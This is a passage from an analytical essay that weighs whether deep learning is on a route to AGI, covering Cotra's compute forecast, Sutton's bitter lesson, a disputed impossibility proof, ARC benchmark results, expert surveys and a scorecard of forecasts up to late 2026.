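
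### Estimating the cost

If computation can replace understanding, the practical question is how much computation is needed. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in a 2020 report. She wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

One of her estimates assumed that an AI could learn using as much computation as a person's brain does while growing up. At 10^15 operations a second for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, this comes to 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, she estimated the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. If about 10^21 small animals are alive at a time, each nervous system performs 10^4 operations a second, and evolution takes 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations.

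Cotra gave most weight to estimates between the two. These assumed a network that uses about as much computation per second as a brain, and extended the trends in how much training larger networks need. The results depended heavily on how long it takes to tell whether an action worked, because a network can learn much faster from predicting a word than from running a company for a year. She combined these estimates with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and estimated a 50% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by around 2050.

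In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI would need, because the two use it so differently. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought new methods would change the amount of computation needed in ways that no steady trend could predict.

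Defenders of Cotra's approach replied that her figures could still serve as rough limits. The evolutionary figure is far too loose to help engineers today, since it is about 100 trillion times the estimated training computation of GPT-6 Astra. The lifetime figure is too low for the methods of a few years ago. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 20 human lifetimes, but the model scored only 27 out of 100 on the ten-ability test.

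The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 and found that its dates looked much too late. He attributed this mainly to its assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Anson Ho and others later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every 30 months reduces the computation needed by a factor of 16, whereas halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000.

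Alexander thought the mistake was understandable, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. That study, which covered image recognition, had found that the computation required halved every 16 months, and Cotra had deliberately chosen a slower rate. Even at the study's rate, the computation required would have fallen only 181-fold over ten years, so the forecast would still have been too late.

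A critic of the review suspected that social pressure had also kept the forecast respectable. When Cotra moved her estimate to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none was simply that algorithms had improved faster. The critic concluded that she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 by making other reasonable choices. Alexander replied that people can raise the same suspicion about anyone who makes a claim, and that a closer look at the report had made him think it less likely.

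The forecast was wrong because researchers found more efficient methods sooner than Cotra expected, and they found them without a theory of intelligence. The error is a reason to distrust precise dates from this kind of argument, but it does not support the claim that understanding must come first.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that trying to build in human understanding usually holds AI back. He wrote that over 70 years, two general methods that make use of growing computation, search and learning, had beaten methods based on what researchers thought they knew about a problem.

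Chess programs that imitated human strategy lost to ones that searched deeply. Go researchers spent years trying to encode expert knowledge so that programs could search less, but the breakthrough came when networks learned by playing against themselves. Speech recognition and vision followed a similar course. In the 1970s, speech programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less.

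Sutton attributed this to researchers planning for the computers they have. On a fixed computer, built-in knowledge gives quick results, which satisfies the people who supply it. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and designs that depend on human knowledge often make poor use of the added computation. He concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that let a system discover those contents for itself.

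The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected the same year, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had built a great deal of knowledge into the successful systems too. For example, convolutional networks are designed so that they don't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of a picture.

Later research supports both of them. In 2020, Google researchers led by Alexey Dosovitskiy trained transformers to recognise images without most of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. With about a million training images, the transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks. With 300 million, they did as well or better, so the advantage of the built-in assumptions disappeared once there was enough data. In continual learning, a system that has to learn a new job from a few days' experience doesn't have millions of examples to make up for lacking such assumptions.

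In *Shared AI Wins* (2008), Hanson had predicted nearly the opposite of what Sutton did. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought AI would need a huge amount of content, and that groups that accumulated and shared it would beat isolated inventors with clever designs. Even babies, he argued, inherit information about which patterns to look for, and their parents tell them a lot. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to work much of this out for itself.

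In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero provided evidence for Yudkowsky's view. It learned Go from the rules and games against itself, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Language models are better evidence for Hanson's view, since they start from an enormous quantity of human writing. But engineers did not have to organise that writing into usable facts, because the models learned from it through gradient descent. Sutton's lesson therefore seems to fit language models, although Sutton now doubts that they are the way forward.

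Sutton's examples therefore count strongly against the view that engineers need a theory of human thought, but they do not show that engineers can do without any understanding. People had to discover search and learning, and the transformer succeeded partly because its inventors knew what parallel chips do well.

### A claimed proof of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that more computation cannot make this approach work. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that no method of learning from examples can find such a program in a realistic amount of time.

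Their proof is about how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n². For an intractable problem, every method eventually needs more than that. At n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs only 10,000, but one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need 40,000 years to finish them.

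The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation s and something a person did in it. Ingenia has to produce a program A, no longer than some limit, which satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. Suppose ten out of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like. A random program is then human-like 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat this by only a small margin ε. If the margin is 1/n² and n is 100, a score of 1.01% is enough. Ingenia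 is also allowed to fail most of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy so that the real one would be at least as hard. They then compared it with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is intractable, given a widely believed assumption closely related to P ≠ NP.

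The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method that can always learn to be slightly more human-like than chance.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh data, and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is almost certainly no perfect program.
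5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

The problem is in step 2. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that Ingenia needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof gives the method data that may have nothing to do with people. A method could fail completely on labels produced by a secret code and still learn human chess moves, which follow the rules of chess.

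The paper's appendix requires the method to work on any data that a computer can generate efficiently. With that requirement the proof is valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. The no-free-lunch theorems have the same limitation, because they too cover problems that nobody needs to solve.

Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out tasks that computers already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", yet networks have been labelling those photographs well since 2012. The proof would even apply to judging whether a picture is brighter than a certain level, which takes a few lines of code.

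One way to repair the argument might be to say that people can carry out almost any procedure, so human behaviour might include patterns as hard as those in the puzzle. But people can hold very little in their heads and use pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include the intermediate steps they write down, learning becomes much easier. If the data leave those steps out, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, just as predicting a coded message is impossible without its key. A complete repair would also have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no learner suited to it could succeed.

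The theorem therefore doesn't establish that learning AGI from data is infeasible. Van Rooij and colleagues also infer from it that current systems must be "decoys" that make errors in exponentially many situations, and that engineers could not avoid the problem by having systems learn one ability at a time. Both conclusions depend on the same step. Even a correct proof would apply only to machines that imitate people, and none of the main definitions of AGI requires a machine to make the same choices as a person.

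They are right that a run of successes does not make AGI inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. He has not proved that human behaviour is easy enough to learn, and he accepts that nobody may ever find a learning method that suits it.

### How Yudkowsky's view changed

Readers still disagree about whether Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that neural networks would not lead to intelligence, or only rejected a bad argument for them and warned that an AI nobody understood would be dangerous. His essays give some support to both readings. He described himself as "emphatically not" using neural networks, and he thought that hopes without insight tend to be unjustified. But he also conceded that some methods would work without understanding, and said their users could not expect a good outcome.

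Neural networks were unimpressive at the time, and one of their best-known successes was reading handwritten digits. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky said the model was somewhat smarter than he had expected scaling to produce. He had underestimated how much developers could achieve by making networks larger, without the insight he had considered so important.

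*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that intelligence can be understood in principle, though decades of research have shown that this is not easy. One reason it gives is the one he gave in 2008, that scientists have usually been wrong when they thought something was permanently mysterious.

In 2008, Yudkowsky told a neural-network enthusiast that even if people could build an AI without understanding it, they would have no way to predict that it would do anything good. He still holds that view. He and Soares now expect companies to build superhuman AI without understanding it, unless governments stop them, and they think it would probably kill everyone.

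## How have predictions about deep learning's limits fared?

Yudkowsky was not alone in underestimating neural networks. The claim that deep learning is not on a route to AGI is hard to refute before someone builds AGI. But people who hold this view usually also name things that deep learning won't be able to do, and many of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### What 25 experts expected

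In 2019 and early 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts about what might stop deep learning from producing a machine that matches average adults on tests of the mental abilities needed for paid work. Fifteen were machine-learning researchers or other computer scientists, and the rest included psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists. Together they named 40 limitations. Some were technical, such as the ease with which slightly altered images fool a network. Others, such as a lack of conscious perception, would be hard to test.

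One pessimist said, "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere," reasoning that it suited well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data, which many important tasks lack. This objection was soon out of date. A few months after the last interviews, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had learned from unlabelled text and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. Another item on the list, networks' poor grasp of grammar, was also soon out of date. One optimist expected modest steps, such as training networks on public code, to lead to superintelligence. Developers took that step and their models became very good at programming, but superintelligence has not followed so far.

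Cremer chose her experts for variety, so her study can't be used to estimate how common each view was. It is more useful for identifying five questions that optimists and pessimists both based their arguments on but answered differently: whether networks form abstract concepts, whether they generalise well, whether they can learn compact models of cause and effect, whether long-term planning emerges when the training environment is complex enough, and whether a system has to learn by acting in the real world.

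### Marcus and the wall

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus made ten criticisms of deep learning, among them that it needed too much data, transferred its skills poorly, could not tell causes from correlations and was too unreliable to trust. He suggested that its progress might be about to stall. He wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols, much as people do in algebra.

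Progress continued over the following eight years. Some of the ten criticisms still hold in a weaker form, since networks need far more data than people do and nobody can fully explain what a large network computes.

In a 2022 essay for Scientific American, Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 had trouble with basic arithmetic, and that Google's image generator Imagen drew astronauts riding horses when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. Later models can do both tasks. Marcus also thought human-level AI was probably still decades away, which may yet prove right. He thought AI was likely to go through "a winter of deflated expectations", and warned that investment would dry up if developers did not make AI reliable. They have only partly succeeded, but customers have paid anyway. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic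 together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026.

Marcus could answer that developers fixed individual failures without fixing their cause. He thinks networks learn superficial patterns, and a developer can fix almost any particular failure by training on enough similar cases. Testing this explanation requires problems that nobody could have prepared for.

### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet published a set of such problems, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as colouring in every closed shape, turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Memorised answers don't help, because every puzzle has its own rule. People need about 30 seconds for a typical puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the newest version of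 the test.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-programmed operations. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records little improvement before 2024, although language models improved enormously in those years. In the 2024 contest, test-time training, in which a network trains further on each puzzle's examples before answering, reached 53.5%. That December, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5% using a huge amount of computation.

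In March 2026, language models that answered without reasoning first still did badly on these puzzles. This supports Chollet's view that larger pretrained networks would not be enough. But both methods that worked are deep learning, so five years of failure were a poor predictor of what deep learning as a whole could do.

In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each. The best score in that year's contest was 24%, according to the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2026 contest, where entries had to run offline, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a strong entry in which a language model writes and tests programs that transform the puzzle grids. Frieder credits its result to many design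 and training choices that complement one another.

High scores on the first two versions of ARC may overstate how well models handle unfamiliar problems. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions that pass a check. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched numbers in the grids to ARC's colours for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours.

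### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players have to work out what their moves do and what the goal is. They are scored on how many moves they need compared with people who are new to the same game, and 100% means matching the human standard on every level. The designers tried to make each game different, and treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

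People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.51% at the benchmark's launch and 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

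In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses the history when it grows too long. Scores differ greatly between the two set-ups for every model scored in both.

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
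| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |

OpenAI had noticed this in July, when the same two changes to memory tripled an earlier model's score (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). The standard set-up lets ARC Prize compare companies' models on equal terms. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember why they made their last move and the adapter contains no hints about the games.

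Other software gives the model more help. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their system scored 99% on the public games, though they used a second model to replay the games that had gone badly and kept the better score. People supplied a strategy for learning a game, but the models still had to discover the rules.

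Marcus might take some credit for this, since the models succeed partly by writing symbolic rules. ARC Prize noticed GPT-6 Astra writing such rules in its own shorthand without being told to. There is also evidence that adding symbolic methods to neural networks improves results. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53%. But in the strongest systems a trained network writes the symbols, which is not the division of labour that most advocates of symbolic AI had in mind.

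### Open problems in mathematics

The largest surprises came in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, rose almost as fast. The best score was 8% in the early 2025 paper that introduced the exam (Phan and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of the model.

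Todd thought AI might do well on problems with known answers through recall or skill at a familiar kind of exercise. He expected a large gap between solving such problems and having new insights, and in 2025 he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about covering networks with loops. In September 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof for a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is also a Millennium Prize problem. These proofs could not have been in the models' training data, because they did not yet exist.

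It is less clear how much we can infer from this about other fields. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can master a field if the underlying network has learned enough about it and the model gets exact feedback on whether its answers are right. Mathematics has an enormous literature and proofs that a computer can check, so it may be the best case for these methods. Hospital managers get slower and much less exact feedback.

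Political forecasting is a harder case for AI because answers may take months to arrive and depend partly on luck. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he suspected that they were the wrong tool because they did not produce new insights. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew that doubt. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting tournament that August, and he thought the mathematical results showed that AI could produce new insights.

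### Where the five questions stand

The optimists among Cremer's experts were largely right about abstraction. To solve most of the hidden ARC puzzles, a system must find rules that apply to new grids, and Claude's mechanism for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also works on a journal's dates. The optimists were partly right about generalisation. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, but models still make mistakes on slightly reworded versions of questions they can answer.

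Models can also learn cause and effect well enough to write down how a game works after experimenting with it. But these games are small, and most let the player undo a move. Success in them is only weak evidence that models can solve problems such as determining whether a drug caused a patient's recovery, where a doctor can't undo the treatment to see what would have happened without it.

Planning has improved faster than most forecasters expected. METR measures it indirectly, by how long people need for the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined expected this time to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. A plan that takes a year to carry out is still well beyond anything these tests measure.

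The last question, about learning by acting, has changed the least. Agents now learn from running programs and playing games, which are easy to repeat and do no damage when they go wrong. Learning from the physical world is much slower, and no results so far show whether AGI needs it.

### What models still get wrong

In November 2026 Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, written in groups of four close variants. They tested 18 models. The best five answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

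Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a model must answer all four variants of a question correctly twice. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, its chance of doing so is 0.97^8, or about 78%. The best models did better than that, which suggests that their mistakes cluster on certain questions. Many of those questions are about pictures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

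*HumanSightBench* (2026) tested basic visual abilities with 2,876 questions and found similar weaknesses. Eight models tried each question three times, and all eight failed every time on 16% of the questions. GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added later, came first in 11 of the 21 abilities but was worse than a Chinese model at perceiving colour. Marcus's complaint in 2022 that a model could not tell who was throwing a baseball therefore still has some merit.

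Physical skill is also far behind. In 2022 Marcus listed driverless cars among the products that companies had announced but never delivered, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. But he also proposed in 2018 testing robots on assembling tents and IKEA shelves from instructions, and robots are still a long way from doing that kind of work as reliably as people. No collection of recorded movements is comparable to the text on the internet, and robots that learn by trial and error learn slowly and break things. Whether this counts against the claim that deep-learning research brings AGI closer depends on the definition of AGI. The ten-ability score leaves out bodily skill, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure includes it.

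ARC-AGI-3 makes models look more sample-efficient than they are. GPT-6 Astra needs few moves to learn a game, but only after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Chollet's measure of intelligence gives less credit for skill that comes from prior knowledge and practice, so a perfect score on his test need not mean human-level intelligence by his own definition. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde tested how far a network can get without such extensive training by training a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1, more than many language models, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. By late 2026, another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, which is higher than the 2025 contest winner's score but still far below the scores of systems built on language models.

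Continual learning remains unsolved too, although developers have found better ways to do without it. Frieder's agents, whose weights do not change during play, record confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files that they consult later in the game. The large gain from the provider adapter suggests that poor memory had caused much of what looked like poor reasoning in these games. But a game takes people 20 minutes at most, and an employee who had to run a department from written notes alone, without ever getting better at the job, would probably fail.

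### Optimists and their dates

Optimists have also made many bad predictions, mostly about dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its results are weak evidence about the average optimist. It also gives a prediction that comes true a year late the same grade as one that never does.

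The table puts some of the sceptics' and optimists' predictions together.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: deep learning will be better than radiologists within five years | Missed; hospitals still rely on radiologists |
| 2018 | Marcus: deep learning may be about to hit a wall | No halt in the next eight years |
| 2022 | Marcus: a winter of deflated expectations is likely | None by late 2026 |
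| 2024 | Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| December 2024 | Median AI researcher in a survey: AI will solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones around 2054 | Happened by November 2026, with the Riemann hypothesis |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman: AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within six months | Missed |
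| July 2025 | Marcus: Eric Schmidt's forecast of AI breakthroughs in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Schmidt was right |
| August 2025 | Todd: AI will score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |

In October 2026 Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and the general public were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, Todd had expected a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% a year before that. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

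Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he counted his own mistakes, and many of the forecasts were numerical, so nobody can reinterpret them afterwards. A better objection is that the forecasts covered only 18 months, when progress happened to be fast. Todd had been unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he forecast about halfway between that trend and the older one, an approach that would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

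Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has not been one. Sceptics who said high test scores would not quickly lead to models that could do people's jobs have a better record than those who said the scores would stay low. Epoch AI's trial of six leading models on its own work also supports the first group, since none of the models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

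It is also possible to learn too much from the sceptics' mistakes. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* argues that researchers who have often proved doubters wrong now tend to dismiss people who say that nobody can predict crime or job performance accurately. The obstacle here may be the world rather than the network, because whether someone commits a crime in five years depends on events that no dataset contains and a larger network cannot recover. Most of the failed predictions about deep learning had a weaker basis, which was that networks could not do something at the time.

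### When does a passed test count?

Each time AI succeeds on a test, some sceptics say the test never measured general intelligence. ARC Prize openly plans for this. In its paper, it calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target", and it intends to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

That can be fair. A test may be one that any general intelligence would pass but that some narrower systems can pass too. Failing it is then strong evidence against generality, and passing it is only weak evidence in favour. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general. If a narrow system would pass the test 60% of the time, a pass raises the chance to

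0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%.

If a narrow system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system isn't narrow to 83%. A sceptic can assume a pass rate of 5% or 60% for narrow systems, but has to choose before the result is known. Someone who assumes 5% while models are failing and 60% once they have passed can never be proved wrong.

Gemini 3's familiarity with the colours of ARC puzzles was a good reason to trust the first two versions of the benchmark less, and would have been even if the scores had been lower. Chollet has also said he will ultimately be satisfied when people can no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard the gap is closing. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 less than two, and a model matched people on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, at least with the adapter.

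Many older predictions were too vague to be scored like this. Cremer's experts disagreed about what deep learning was, and she later said that views nobody could yet test had played a role on both sides. Even a prediction with a date and a benchmark can be too vague. Consider a hypothetical prediction, made in March 2026, that leading models would still score below 80% on ARC-AGI-3 in December. It would be right for GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard set-up but wrong with the adapter, and wrong for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2% in the standard set-up. The prediction would have needed to specify which models and supporting software counted.

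A prediction also has to say what follows if it fails. A sceptic might predict that by the end of 2028, no system whose abilities come mainly from gradient descent will learn an unfamiliar office job from a month's experience as well as a typical new employee does, whatever notes and tools it uses. Employers could judge the work without knowing whether the system or an employee had done it. If such a system succeeded, the sceptic could still doubt that it was an AGI, but could no longer give a lack of continual learning as the reason.

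## Are new ideas needed, and does present research help to find them?

Building a system that can learn an unfamiliar office job in a month may require ideas that nobody has had yet. Many researchers think AGI will require new ideas, not just larger versions of today's models. Today's research could still help people find those ideas, but it could also draw people and money away from the search.

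### What the surveys asked

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). This is the figure sceptics quote most often. The society asked its community about 17 topics and received 475 responses.

Some accounts of this result changed the question. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* put language models in its headline, and IBM's *Beyond big models* said most of the researchers believed deep learning alone wasn't enough. The question mentioned neither language models nor deep learning. Someone who expects AGI to come from a neural network with a new kind of memory would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who thinks neural networks can't lead to AGI. "Current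 AI approaches" is also vague. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only in September 2024, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a current approach and others as a new one.

The sample has limits too. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, compared with 19% for corporate research. Respondents could also skip topics. Just over 55% answered the questions about reasoning and 31% answered those about robots and other systems with bodies, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. Even 147 answers (31% of 475) would leave a margin of error of only about seven points. Who chose to answer matters more than how many did, because the society has many members who work on logic, planning and other alternatives to deep learning. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8%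 estimated that human-level reasoning requires at least 50% symbolic techniques. That estimate looks doubtful now that trained networks prove famous conjectures, although they often use programs and proof checkers.

Experts have misjudged methods before. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an online copy of their paper, reports that cognitive science came first with 47.9%, ahead of neural networks with 39.6%, faster hardware with 37.3% and large datasets with 35.5%. Most of the progress since then has come from the last three. However, 32.5% chose methods that nobody yet knew, and they may still turn out to be right.

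Larger and newer surveys have mostly covered other topics. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed what 4,260 researchers said in mid-2024 about risks and benefits. They think surveys of predictions hide how uncertain researchers are. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that many of them don't expect development to stall by itself, though people can also want a slowdown because of harms unrelated to AGI.

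A panel of 12 experts whom Stanford University asked to assess the state of AI offers the closest thing to a newer verdict on scaling. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks it is running short of good new data and has become too expensive. The panel expects progress to depend more now on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. These are all compatible with deep learning, so the panel's doubts about scaling do not support the direction claim.

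In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is arguably whether scaling is enough or new approaches are needed. They add that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Counting opinions can't settle this disagreement, so the reasons behind them matter more.

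### Four accounts of what is missing

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research with much bigger computers. He said companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, but he doubted that making everything 100 times larger would transform what models can do.

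Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every trick with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first, with even more practice, which would explain why they can pass very hard tests and then make silly mistakes in ordinary work. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to take five to 20 years.

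Sutton objected to the same podcaster in September 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, as animals do. Predicting text has no effect on the world, so it produces no feedback from the world, and a model in use doesn't change when its predictions about events are wrong. Sutton thinks systems that learn continually from their own experience will overtake language models. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers partly meets this objection, since a failed program provides some feedback, but that training stops before the developer releases the model.

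Ordinary training also works poorly for continual learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two new kinds of picture. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no intermediate layers. The network was losing its ability to learn new skills, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Occasionally giving a few little-used units fresh random weights largely prevented the loss.

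LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found a company called AMI Labs, thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes.

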